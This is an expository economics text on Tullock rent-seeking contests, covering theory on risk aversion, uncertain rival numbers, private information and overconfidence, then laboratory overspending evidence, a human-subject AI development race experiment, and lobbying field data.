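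$$\frac{X}{V} = \frac{k}{aV}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n-k}, \qquad k = 1-e^{-aV}$$

| Contestants | Risk neutral | $aV = 1$ | $aV = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 46.2% | 38.1% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 53.4% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 80% | 57.9% | 41.8% |
| 10 | 90% | 60.7% | 42.6% |
| Very many | 100% | 63.2% | 43.2% |

Two moderately risk-averse contestants spend nearly as much as two risk-neutral ones, but extra rivals add much less to total spending than they would under risk neutrality. The third contestant adds 16.7 dollars if everyone is risk neutral, about 7 if $aV = 1$, and 2.4 if $aV = 2$.

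Risk aversion can even raise spending in small contests. When two equal contestants compete, an extra dollar spent on tickets is gone whether the contestant wins or loses, so spending it lowers expected utility by the average of what a dollar is worth to a winner and to a loser. The benefit depends on the gap in utility between winning and losing, and so on the average value of a dollar over the wealth levels in between. Risk aversion raises spending if the second average is larger, which depends on how the value of a dollar changes with wealth.

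Economists call contestants *prudent* if the value they place on an extra dollar falls quickly at first and then levels off as their wealth rises. The average of that value at the two end points, wealth after losing and wealth after winning, is then larger than its average over the range between them, and the contestants spend less than risk-neutral ones would. If the value falls in a straight line, they spend exactly 25 dollars each. If it falls slowly at first and then faster, they spend more. For example, two contestants who start with 50 dollars and have utility $w - w^3/100{,}000$, where $w$ is wealth, spend 26.6 dollars each.

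Cornes and Hartley report that Konrad and Schlesinger found this ambiguity for any finite number of equal contestants, and that Nicolas Treich proved that prudence removes it. The ambiguity is probably unimportant in practice, since the standard utility functions, including the one with constant absolute risk aversion, are prudent. It also disappears as the contest grows. Nearly everyone then loses, so the cost of a ticket depends on what a dollar is worth to a loser, and a dollar is worth more to a risk-averse person who loses than to one who wins.

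Cornes and Hartley extend Treich's result to unequal contestants, provided that nobody wins more than half the time. The condition matters because a risk-averse favourite can spend more as insurance against losing. Suppose two risk-neutral contestants have unit costs of 1 and 4. The favourite spends 16 dollars and wins 80 percent of the time. If the favourite is instead risk averse, with $aV = 1$, it spends 17.8 dollars and wins 84 percent of the time. Total effective effort rises from 20 units to 21.1, but total spending falls from 32 dollars to 31 because the underdog cuts back.

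#### Who stays in

When contestants differ in risk aversion, the more risk-averse ones drop out first. With a prize of 100 dollars and a unit cost of 1, a contestant with risk aversion $a = 0.02$ drops out once total effort reaches 43.2 units, and one with $a = 0.01$ drops out at 63.2. Two contestants with $a = 0.01$ produce 46.2 units together, enough to keep out everyone with $a = 0.02$. Three risk-neutral contestants produce 66.7 and keep out both types.

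This selection partly undoes the effect of risk aversion. Cornes and Hartley show that if all contestants have the same costs, only the least risk-averse type stays active in a large contest, and the dissipation share approaches the limit for that type. When costs differ too, a low cost can offset risk aversion. A contestant with $a = 0.01$ and a unit cost of 0.6 stays active until total effort reaches 105 units, a higher threshold than that of a risk-neutral rival with a unit cost of 1. As with risk-neutral contestants, nobody drops out when $r$ is below 1.

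Risk aversion can also give a plain raffle more than one equilibrium. In an example by Cornes and Hartley, scaled here to a prize of 100 dollars, one equilibrium has ten identical contestants spending 5.63 dollars each. In others, any three of them spend 18.40 dollars each and the other seven spend nothing. Total spending is about the same, 56 dollars in the first case and 55 in the second. The example uses a utility function under which people become more averse to a given gamble as they get richer, which is unusual. Multiple equilibria cannot occur under constant absolute risk aversion. Cornes and Hartley suspect the same is true when risk aversion falls with wealth, but they could not prove it. Under conditions that ensure a single equilibrium, they show that a new active contestant still raises total effective effort and lowers every active incumbent's chance of winning.

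### An unknown number of rivals

A firm that lobbies for a licence may not know how many others want it. Suppose there are either two or four contestants, with equal probability, and nobody learns which before spending.

A contestant who finds itself in this contest should think four is more likely than two. The larger contest has twice as many places, so a contestant is twice as likely to be in it, and the odds are two to one. Its best spending is the average of what it would spend in each case, weighted by those odds:

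$$x = \tfrac{1}{3}\times 25 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 18.75 \approx 20.8$$

There are three contestants on average, so expected total spending is 62.5 dollars. Three contestants who knew their number would spend 66.7. (Contestants who overlooked the adjustment and kept to even odds would spend 21.9 each, for an expected total of 65.6, which is still lower.)

The 62.5 dollars is also the average of 50 and 75, the totals for two and four contestants who know their number. So in a plain raffle, not knowing the number of contestants does not itself reduce average spending. The total is lower than with three contestants for certain because each additional contestant adds less than the one before. Going from three contestants to two lowers the total by 16.7 dollars, while going from three to four raises it by only 8.3.

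Roger Myerson and Karl Wärneryd proved in 2006 that if at least one contestant is certain to take part, uncertainty about the number of contestants always lowers total spending, compared with a contest where the number is known and equal to the average. Without that condition, the result can fail. If a contest is equally likely to draw two contestants or none, the average number is one and average total spending is 25 dollars, whereas a single contestant who knew it was alone would spend almost nothing. Myerson and Wärneryd suggest that their result helps explain the Tullock paradox, though in the earlier example uncertainty lowers the total by only about four dollars.

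The gap grows when the number of contestants varies more. In *A note on Poisson contests*, Kahana and Klunover assume that this number follows a Poisson distribution, as it does when a great many people each have a small chance of turning up. They find that expected total effort is lower than when the number is known and equal to the average, provided that the average is at least two and returns to effort are constant or decreasing. With an average of three contestants and a prize of 100 dollars, expected total effort is about 54 dollars.

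Lim and Matros (2009), in *Contests with a stochastic number of players*, let each potential contestant take part with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. Individual spending first rises with $p$ and then falls when there are more than two potential contestants. For ten of them and a prize of 100 dollars:

| Probability that each takes part | Each participant spends | Expected total |
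|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 30% | 18.9 | 56.7 |
| 100% | 9 | 90 |

When the participation probability $p$ is 10 percent, a participant has a fair chance of being alone, in which case its spending is wasted. At 100 percent, all its potential rivals take part. Expected total spending rises throughout this range, and Lim and Matros prove that it always rises with both $p$ and the number of potential contestants.

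Contestants can also accidentally spend more in total than the prize is worth. If each has a 30 percent chance of turning up, six or more do so about 5 percent of the time, and they then spend at least 113 dollars between them on a prize of 100. Contestants don't randomise their spending here, so they overspend only when more rivals turn up than expected.

An organiser who knows the number of contestants may not be able to keep it secret. Suppose it wants high spending in the contest with two or four contestants. If there are two, it gains by saying so, because each will spend 25 dollars instead of 20.8. If there are four, it would prefer to say nothing, but contestants will infer from its silence that there are four. Lim and Matros find that an organiser who can choose whether to disclose the number always reveals it.

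### Private information about costs

Contestants may know how many rivals they have but not how strong those rivals are. Wasser (2010), in *Rent-seeking Contests under Symmetric and Asymmetric Information*, draws each contestant's unit cost at random and compares three cases, in which contestants know everyone's costs, only their own, or nobody's, including their own. The table shows total spending and then total effective effort, for a prize of 100 dollars and unit costs spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5:

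| Contestants | Know all costs | Know only their own | Know none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.8 / 52.3 | 47.9 / 52.4 | 50 / 50 |
| 3 | 59.2 / 68.9 | 62.5 / 71.5 | 66.7 / 66.7 |
| 5 | 65.3 / 85.3 | 72.1 / 89.3 | 80 / 80 |
| 10 | 71.4 / 106.8 | 77.5 / 110 | 90 / 90 |

Contestants who know nothing about costs spend the most, because they all act as if their unit cost were the average, 1. Once they know their own costs, low-cost contestants produce more and high-cost ones less, so effective effort rises while spending falls. The difference is tiny with two contestants but large with ten, because a bigger group is likely to include several low-cost contestants who discourage the rest.

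Wasser proves that total effective effort is lowest when nobody knows any costs, as long as every contestant has the same average cost. He finds no general ranking between knowing all costs and knowing only one's own. If each of two contestants is either strong or weak, they make more effort when each knows only its own cost than when both costs are known, provided weakness is more likely than strength. They make less if strength is more likely. The ranking also depends on whether contestants are uncertain about costs or about the value of the prize. Two contestants with the same average valuation make more effort on average when neither knows any valuation than when each knows its own.

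His model also gives each contestant some free tickets, which one can think of as effort made before the contest. Adding rivals can then reduce total spending instead of raising it. Suppose each contestant starts with 10 free tickets and treats its unit cost as 1. Total spending is 30 dollars with two contestants, 36.7 with three, 30 with five, and nothing with ten. Each newcomer brings 10 more free tickets, which dilute the tickets that contestants buy. With enough contestants, buying any is no longer worthwhile.

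Gallice (2014), in *Rent-seeking contests with private valuations*, assumes that contestants know even less. Each knows what the prize is worth to itself and what it is worth on average, but not how valuations are distributed. A contestant treats all its rivals as average, and spends

$$x_i = \frac{n-1}{n}\sqrt{\bar v\,v_i} - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^2 \bar v$$

where $v_i$ is its own valuation and $\bar v$ is the average. If this is negative, it stays out. Contestants with above-average valuations always take part, while the others may drop out as the number of rivals grows.

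In Gallice's example, four contestants value the prize at 36, 25, 16 and 9 dollars and believe the average is 16. They spend 9, 6, 3 and 0 dollars, or 18 in total. If they knew one another's valuations, they would spend about 15.4 in total, and the third would spend only 0.6. The third contestant spends 3 dollars expecting to win a quarter of the time and make an average profit of a dollar, but actually wins a sixth of the time and loses an average of 33 cents. The model assumes that contestants ignore the possibility that their rivals differ from the average, which more careful contestants would consider.

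In both models, a contestant spends at most a quarter of what the prize is worth to it. Under private information, its spending in a raffle is the average of $V p_i(1-p_i)$ over the rivals it might face, and $p_i(1-p_i)$ never exceeds a quarter. Gallice's contestants apply the same formula to the chance of winning they expect to have, even if that expectation is wrong.

### Overconfidence

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, study contestants who each believe that one of their own tickets counts as $\lambda$ tickets, where $\lambda$ is more than 1. Each one thinks its chance of winning is $\lambda/(\lambda+n-1)$, when it is really $1/n$. Contestants know that their rivals are overconfident, but each believes its own judgement to be correct. In the plain raffle, each spends

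$$x = \frac{\lambda\,(n-1)}{(\lambda+n-1)^2}\,V$$

Spending is highest when a contestant thinks it has an even chance, which happens at $\lambda = n-1$. Below that point, more confidence makes a long shot look worth pursuing. Above it, a contestant thinks that it can win comfortably with less effort. Total spending on a 100-dollar prize is:

| Contestants | $\lambda = 1$ (accurate) | $\lambda = 1.5$ | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 4$ |
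|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 48 | 44.4 | 32 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 73.5 | 75 | 66.7 |
| 5 | 80 | 99.2 | 111.1 | 125 |
| 10 | 90 | 122.4 | 148.8 | 213 |

Overconfidence always lowers spending when there are two contestants, but moderate overconfidence raises it when there are more. With five or more, total spending can exceed the prize, which never happens on average in equilibrium when contestants have accurate beliefs. For example, if five contestants with $\lambda = 2$ compete for 100 dollars, each believes they will win a third of the time. Each spends 22.2 dollars and expects a profit of 11.1, but wins only a fifth of the time and loses 2.2 dollars on average. Overconfidence could therefore account for overspending in experiments with many contestants, but not in those with two.

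The prediction for two contestants depends on what they misjudge. In an earlier model by Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst, an overconfident contestant underestimates its costs and so tries harder even against a single rival. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, who discuss this model, argue that people usually know the stakes and the effort required but overestimate their chances of winning. That is plausible for a lobbyist but less so for a research project, where the effort required is hard to judge.

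Overconfidence also brings in more contestants. Suppose anyone who stays out can earn 10 dollars elsewhere. Three accurate contestants will enter for a 100-dollar prize and spend a total of 66.7 dollars. With $\lambda = 2$, five will enter and spend a total of 111 dollars. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove that the number of entrants always rises with overconfidence, even when it makes each entrant spend more.

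These entrants can drive out people who judge their chances correctly. Such a person stays out once the others' total spending reaches the value of the prize, and so competes against four contestants with $\lambda = 2$, who spend 96 dollars in total, but not against five. If the five were extremely overconfident, with $\lambda$ above about 10.5, they would think that winning took little effort. Their total spending would fall back below the 100-dollar prize, and the accurate contestant would return.

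## Laboratory experiments: group size, entry and unequal rivals

Economists can test the theory's exact predictions for a raffle by having people play one for money. People mostly respond to bigger prizes and extra rivals in the direction the theory predicts, but they spend far more than it predicts, and the excess grows with the number of contestants.

### How an experiment works

*Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests* (Lim, Matros and Turocy, 2014) uses a design close to the standard one. In each round, subjects receive an *endowment* of 1,200 tokens and simultaneously choose how many to spend competing for a prize of 1,000 tokens, keeping the rest. A plain raffle decides the winner. The screen then shows each subject how much the others spent in total and the subject's resulting chance of winning, and then the outcome of the draw.

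Before playing, subjects answer questions that test whether they can work out expected earnings. They then play ten rounds, and the computer randomly forms new groups each round, so nobody can build up an understanding with a particular rival. At the end, the experimenters pick one round at random and pay each subject a dollar for every 100 tokens earned in it, plus five dollars for turning up.

Sheremeta (2018) points out in *Experimental Research on Contests* that researchers using field data usually see only performance, which mixes effort with ability and luck. In the laboratory, they see effort itself and set the prize, the costs and the number of rivals. But the stakes are small. Subjects in this experiment played for about ten dollars, each deciding alone under a rule that the experimenter had just explained. The results show a good deal about how people handle the strategic problem,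 but much less about how an organisation would handle it with billions at stake.

### How much people overspend

In the first Tullock contest experiment, Millner and Pratt (1989) had pairs of subjects compete for eight dollars. In equilibrium each subject spends $2, but they spent $2.24 on average. Later experiments mostly found larger gaps. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviews 30 studies of raffles between equal contestants. In 28 of them, subjects spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount, by 10 to 256 percent, and the median excess was 72 percent. Two contestants who overspend by 72 percent together spend 86 percent of the prize's value instead of 50 percent. In several of the studies, subjects lost money on average.

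These results deepen the Tullock paradox, because they suggest that real rivals should spend even more than the theory predicts.

Subjects also overspend in all-pay auctions, but average effort is close to the prediction in rank-order tournaments, where the best performance wins and performance depends partly on luck.

Across the 30 studies, Sheremeta found that subjects overspent more when their endowments were large relative to the prize and when they faced more rivals. These two factors and whether subjects kept the same opponents throughout account for about 45 percent of the variation in overspending between studies. For two contestants with endowments equal to the prize, his regression predicts overspending of only about 22 percent.

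His regression assumes a straight-line relationship between endowment and overspending. Chowdhury and Moffatt question this in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, a comment that takes its title from the survey. They point to an experiment by Kyung Hwan Baik and co-authors in which overspending rose and then fell as the endowment increased.

### What more contestants do

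Lim and colleagues tested groups of two, four and nine, with three sessions for each size. Each subject played in only one group size, which makes this the cleanest of the comparisons below.

Lisa Anderson and Sarah Stafford had earlier asked each subject, in a single play, how much they would spend in several situations, including groups of two to ten. They used two prizes, one twice the size of the other. In *Endogenous entry in contests*, Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2010) ran a third experiment, in which group size depended on how many people chose to enter. The table shows total spending as a percentage of the prize. The figures for Morgan and colleagues are from their smaller prize.

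| Contestants | Equilibrium | Lim and colleagues | Anderson and Stafford, small prize | Anderson and Stafford, large prize | Morgan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 66 | 97 | 90 | 86 |
| 3 | 67 | | 120 | 132 | 97 |
| 4 | 75 | 120 | 180 | 141 | 174 |
| 5 | 80 | | 285 | 242 | |
| 9 | 89 | 293 | | | |
| 10 | 90 | | 265 | 222 | |

Total spending rises with the number of contestants in every experiment, apart from a small fall between five and ten contestants in Anderson and Stafford's data. It also rises much faster than equilibrium spending. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, going from four contestants to nine added about 1,735 tokens to total spending, compared with about 139 in equilibrium.

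The total grew so fast because individual spending barely changed with group size. Subjects spent an average of 331 tokens in groups of two, 300 in groups of four and 326 in groups of nine, compared with equilibrium amounts of 250, 188 and 99. The averages of the three nine-person sessions ranged from 251 to 380, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of group size on individual spending. But even in the session with the lowest spending, the average group of nine spent more than twice the value of the prize.

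Subjects in groups of nine spent an average of 326 tokens a round and won 111. The best reply to what the others were spending was to spend nothing. Subjects learned this slowly if at all, and estimated average spending fell only from 345 tokens in the first round to 307 in the tenth.

In larger groups, more subjects spent nothing or almost nothing, while others spent very large amounts. These changes roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed stable.

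Other experiments found that individual spending does fall with group size. In a 2011 experiment by Sheremeta, subjects in groups of four each spent about a quarter of the prize, while subjects in pairs, who competed for a prize half as large, each spent about a third. The equilibrium shares are 19 percent for groups of four and 25 percent for pairs. His later review describes the rise in total spending with group size as well supported, and adds that spending per person may fall.

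The effect of group size may also depend on whether subjects keep the same opponents. *Group Size and Matching Protocol in Contests* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2020) examines this question. Subjects who meet the same rivals repeatedly may learn to hold back together, though Sheremeta found no significant difference across his 30 studies. Luke Boosey and co-authors found in 2017 that subjects also overspend less when they don't know how many rivals they have, in contests where a subject had a real chance of being alone.

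### Why people overspend

Some overspending may simply be error. Economists often model this with a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which people choose better options more often than worse ones but not always, and allow for the same imprecision in others. A completely confused subject would pick any amount between zero and the endowment with equal probability, so a larger endowment should lead to more spending. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four competing for 120 tokens, where the equilibrium is 22.5 each. Confused subjects would average 30 tokens with an endowment of 60 and 20 with an endowment of 40. His subjects averaged 29.3 and 21.0. (They were also richer with the larger endowment, which may have made them freer with their money.)

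He argues that error also explains why two studies in his survey found no significant overspending, because endowments in both were small relative to the prize, but this explanation fits only one of them. In the study by Schmidt and co-authors, random choice would average 10 tokens, below the equilibrium of 13.5, and subjects spent 9.4. In Shogren and Baik's study, random choice would average 12, above the equilibrium of 8, yet subjects spent 8.11.

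Error also has to increase with group size to fit the data. Lim and colleagues estimated that subjects in groups of nine chose half as precisely as subjects in pairs. When subjects changed their spending between rounds, 65 percent of the changes in pairs were towards the best reply to the previous round, compared with 49 percent in groups of nine, which is no better than chance. The best reply depends only on the others' total spending, which the screen showed in every treatment, so the calculation was no harder in larger groups.

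Wrong beliefs about rivals cannot explain these averages. In a raffle for 1,000 tokens, the best reply is never more than 250, whatever the others spend, but all three group sizes averaged 300 or more. Overconfidence as Santos-Pinto and Sekeris model it cannot explain them either, since their contestants also never spend more than a quarter of the prize. In an experiment by Miguel Fonseca, subjects overspent even when they could see what their opponent had spent before choosing.

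People may also enjoy winning for its own sake. After 30 rounds of a contest for 120 tokens, Sheremeta asked his subjects how much they would spend to win a prize of zero. More than 40 percent spent something, and those who spent more on the zero prize had also tended to spend more on the 120 tokens (rank correlation 0.31). Some of them may have been confused or thought the experimenter expected them to bid.

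If winning is worth an extra $w$, contestants behave as though the prize were $V + w$. To produce the average spending that Lim and colleagues observed with a 10-dollar prize, $w$ would have to be about 3 dollars in a pair, 6 in a group of four and 23 in a group of nine. A fixed pleasure in winning cannot explain the effect of group size, because the pleasure would have to grow rapidly with the number of people beaten.

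Others may care about doing better than their rivals. Mago and co-authors estimated that 67 percent of their subjects did, and that 51 percent got some pleasure from winning. The desire to do better than rivals can explain much of the excess spending in small groups, because contestants who care only about the difference between their own earnings and everyone else's will, in equilibrium, spend the whole prize between them, but no more. The groups of nine spent almost three times the prize.

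Another proposal is that people overrate small chances and underrate large ones. Using a standard estimate of this bias, Sheremeta calculates that two contestants would each spend 13 percent of the prize instead of the 25 percent in the ordinary equilibrium, and 15 contestants would each spend 7 percent instead of 6. With nine contestants, the same formula gives about 8.5 percent instead of 9.9. The bias therefore lowers spending in most laboratory groups.

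Mistakes also lose contestants little money on average. In a four-person raffle for 100 dollars, a contestant who spends the equilibrium amount of 18.75 expects to gain 6.25. One who spends twice as much still expects to gain 2.50, and the randomness of the draw makes the difference hard to notice. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy tested this by giving some subjects a share of the prize in proportion to their spending instead of a chance to win all of it. Spending came closer to the equilibrium and varied less between subjects. But sharing the prize also removes the pleasure of winning, so either mistakes or that pleasure could explain the result.

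Price and Sheremeta found that subjects spent less when they had earned their endowment, and less when they received it in instalments rather than as a lump sum. When Cason and co-authors let two rivals talk, the rivals usually agreed to spend almost nothing.

None of these explanations fits all the data. Error accounts for the most findings, because it predicts that overspending rises with both endowments and group size, but it doesn't explain why people choose less carefully in larger groups.

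### When people can stay out

In most of these experiments, subjects must enter the contest. Morgan and colleagues instead let them choose between entering and taking a fixed sum. In theory, the fixed sum limits entry just as an entry fee does, because entrants give up that money. If entrants overspend, even fewer people should enter, and those who lose money should learn to stay out. The subjects played 50 rounds, and after each one they saw what entrants had spent and what entrants and non-entrants had earned.

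Letting people choose whether to enter only partly corrected overspending. When the prize was small, entry and spending fell over time but stayed above the equilibrium, and entrants earned about 5 percent less than those who stayed out. When the prize was large, spending came close to the equilibrium, but too few people entered throughout, and entrants earned about 10 percent more than those who stayed out. Anderson and Stafford found that an entry fee reduced the number of entrants, as the theory predicts, but those who entered still spent more than the equilibrium amount.

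The option to stay out can restrain even people who care about doing better than others. Suppose that three people from a pool of six enter a contest, and that each cares only about how their earnings compare with the average of the other five. The outsiders' earnings don't depend on what the entrants spend, so an entrant has less to gain by spending heavily to hurt rivals. Morgan and colleagues show that entrants then spend $N/(N-1)$ times as much as they would if they cared only about their own earnings, where $N$ is the size of the pool. Here that is 20 percent more. If all six enter, they also spend 20 percent more, which is enough to use up the whole prize.

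Women earned less than men in these contests but entered just as often, whereas in other experiments women were less willing to enter tournaments. Their lower earnings fit Price and Sheremeta's finding that women spent 25 percent more than men in a four-person raffle. Subjects with identical costs and prizes can thus differ considerably in how hard they compete, which the theory of equal contestants does not account for.

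### Unequal rivals

Sheremeta's review finds good support for the discouragement effect in raffles, all-pay auctions and tournaments, so making rivals more equal generally raises effort in these experiments. March and Sahm's raffle experiment is a partial exception, because only the weaker side reduced its effort.

Group size can affect strong and weak players in opposite ways. Andreoni and Brownback (2014), in *Grading on a Curve*, compared all-pay auctions with two bidders and one prize against auctions with 20 bidders and ten prizes. Half the bidders win in both, but in the larger auction low-skilled subjects tried less and high-skilled subjects tried more. A weak student in a class of two may face someone weaker, but a class of 20 almost certainly includes some strong students, and a weak student has little hope of finishing in the top half.

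The evidence is less clear on whether weak contestants drop out altogether at the participation threshold. In Anderson and Stafford's experiment, fewer people entered when costs differed between contestants. In *Colonel Blotto* games, where two players divide their budgets among several simultaneous battles, the player with the smaller budget gives up on some battles and concentrates on the rest, as the theory predicts. Both results suggest that weak contestants withdraw, but laboratory choices are too noisy to show a sharp cutoff, and many equal contestants also spend nothing when in theory they should compete.

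Overspending also lowers the unit cost above which competing is unprofitable. In equilibrium, two leaders with a unit cost of 1 keep out anyone with a unit cost of 2 or more. The pairs studied by Lim and colleagues spent 662 tokens instead of the equilibrium 500, so a third contestant with a unit cost above about 1.5 would have lost money by competing. Their groups of four spent 1,200, so a newcomer would have needed a unit cost below 0.83 to profit. If real contestants overspend like this, fewer rivals can compete profitably than in equilibrium, although the experiments also show that people often compete when it is unprofitable.

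### A race between two AI developers

In a raffle, more effort costs money but is not dangerous. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a contest in which going faster also means taking risks. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338. Each person played a company racing one other company. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine.

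The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth two pounds, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned small amounts each round, from 0.6 points for a Safe choice against an Unsafe rival to 2.4 for an Unsafe choice against a Safe rival. The winner, or both players if they tied, might then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the treatment.

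Every Unsafe choice adds half a step, so the player who chose Unsafe more often always wins. The following table gives a player's expected points over nine rounds.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | One Unsafe round against an always-Safe rival | Always Unsafe against an always-Safe rival | Both always Unsafe | Always Safe against an always-Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
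| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always choose Safe do far better than two who always choose Unsafe. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against a Safe rival wins the whole prize with a setback risk of only 10 percent. As in an all-pay auction, the smallest lead is decisive, so players are strongly tempted to edge ahead even when the maximum risk is severe.

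Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions: that people would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. After the first round, subjects chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both treatments. In a 10 percent treatment that the researchers added later, subjects chose it 64 percent of the time, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. That comparison is less reliable because the treatments ran at different times and drew on different people. South Africans made up 69 percent of the subjects in the 10 percent treatment and 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment.

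The results in the paper's title come from exploratory analyses run after the registered predictions failed. The clearest pattern is that players responded to their rival. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The registered type of analysis, which allows some pairs to be riskier than others throughout, gives a weaker effect, with odds about 1.3 times as high and a p-value of 0.057.

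The evidence about falling behind is thinner. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, with a p-value of 0.048 when the regression included the player's first-round choice and 0.113 when it did not. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those who were further ahead were more likely to choose it again. Position is hard to separate from habit in this game, because a player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival. The experiment therefore suggests the hypothesis that falling behind drives unsafe development, but a new experiment would have to test it.

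To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model of a population that uses four strategies. Two are always Safe and always Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, and differ in whether they start with Safe or Unsafe. Individuals compare their earnings with one another's and tend to imitate strategies that earn more, while a few switch strategy at random. When earnings strongly affect imitation, the strategy that does best depends on the maximum risk:

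- At 10 percent, always choosing Unsafe does best.
- At 60 percent, the best strategy is to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival.
- At 90 percent, it is to start with Safe and then copy.

In the version that best fits the experiment, earnings matter much less. An individual adopts a rival strategy that earns 50 points more 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the choice were random. The model reproduces the overall pattern across treatments, with more Unsafe choices at 10 percent than at the two higher levels. But none of its four strategies depends on who is ahead, so the fit does not support the claim about falling behind.

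The experiment also leaves out two things that matter for real races. It always has two players, so it cannot show whether a third would make the others less careful. A setback harms only the player who suffers it, and never one who has lost the race. If a rival's recklessness could also ruin the loser, a player would have reason to fear the rival's Unsafe choices even after giving up on winning, and might gain by slowing down if that led the rival to slow down too.

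## Field data: lobbying, Bitcoin mining, innovation contests and golf

Laboratory subjects spend more than the Tullock lottery model predicts, but companies seeking government favours seem to spend far less. Field data are harder to interpret because researchers rarely see both what contestants spend and what the prize is worth to them. Lobbying data show some of the spending, Bitcoin mining data come closest to showing both, and data from programming contests and golf show only performance.

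### Lobbying and the Tullock paradox

In 1972 Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaign spending was about 200 million dollars, while federal spending and regulation affected hundreds of billions. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found the puzzle intact three decades later. Candidates, parties and other organisations raised and spent about 3 billion dollars on the 2000 elections, and the federal government spent 2 trillion that year. The gap is wider still for some industries:

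| Industry | Political contributions | What was at stake | Contributions as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | $13.2 million (2000) | $134 billion in contracts (2000) | 0.01% |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million (2000) | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies (1999) | 2% |
| Crops | $3.3 million (2000) | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports (2000) | 0.015% |
| Dairy | $1.3 million (2000) | Almost $1 billion in price supports (2002 law) | 0.13% |
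| Sugar | $192,000 (1985) | Over $5 billion in five years | 0.004% |

These shares understate dissipation. A defence contractor has to build the weapons, so its prize is the profit, not the whole contract. If profits were 5 percent of contract value, the defence prize would be 6.7 billion dollars, and contributions would be 0.2 percent of it. Contributions also leave out what firms pay lobbyists. But even if defence firms' total spending were ten times their contributions, they would spend only 2 percent of the prize, whereas two equal contestants in a raffle together spend 50 percent.

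Estimates for whole economies are much higher. Tollison reports Krueger's estimates of 7 percent of national product for India and 15 percent for Turkey, and David Laband and John Sophocleus's estimate of almost half of American national product in 1985. These estimates don't contradict the paradox. Krueger assumed that contestants spend the whole prize, which is the claim in dispute, and Laband and Sophocleus counted locks, insurance, police and the military. Tollison objects that a lock is wasteful only if there is a feasible way to put the resources to better use, and that where theft is likely, a lock makes property more productive. *Empirical Evidence on Rent-Seeking Costs* (del Rosal, 2019) reports that studies that do test for full dissipation find it "far from complete".

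### Which explanations are large enough

Many of the factors analyzed in earlier sections lower spending, and economists have offered most of them as explanations of the paradox, but they differ greatly in how much they can explain. Suppose that lobbyists spend 1 percent of the prize, which is a high estimate given the table.

- **Unequal rivals.** Two contestants in a raffle spend 1 percent of the prize only if one has about 200 times the unit cost of the other.
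- **Risk aversion.** With constant absolute risk aversion, contestants for a billion-dollar prize spend 1 percent of it only if each would trade an even chance of winning the billion for a sure 7 million dollars. Few large companies are that cautious.
- **Uncertainty about the number of rivals.** In the earlier example with either two or four contestants, this lowered total spending by only about 4 dollars out of 67.
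- **Low decisiveness.** Two equal contestants spend $r/2$ of the prize, so $r$ would have to be 0.02. Spending twice as much as a rival would then raise the chance of winning from 50 percent to only 50.3 percent.

Legal limits also do little to explain why contributions are so small. American companies and unions give mainly through political action committees, which collect voluntary donations from managers or members. In the 2000 elections a committee could give a candidate 10,000 dollars, but Ansolabehere and colleagues report that only 4 percent of committdees' contributions to congressional candidates came near that limit, and the average was 1,700 dollars. If the active corporate, union and trade committees had given the maximum to every member of Congress seeking re-election, they would have given about 40 times as much. Of the 500 largest American companies, 40 percent had no committee.

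Low decisiveness has the most direct evidence of the four. Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 studies of how contributions affect votes in Congress. In three out of four instances, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support. They then analyzed how often House members voted with the American Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. In their simplest model, an extra $60,000 from corporate committees raised a member's score by at most 2 points out of 100, while a change of party moved it by more than 30. The effect of money disappeared when they compared each member only with his or her own record over time.

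That comparison matters because lobbies give to legislators who already agree with them, which makes money look more powerful than it is. But it relies on recorded votes, which come at the end of the process, and a lobby may get more from a clause that a committee quietly added earlier. One study of sugar subsidies, by contrast, found that a $3,000 contribution almost guaranteed a vote and that the subsidy would have failed without the industry's money. If that is right, the sugar industry paid less than $1 for every $25,000 it received, and it is hard to see why other industries did not rush to do the same.

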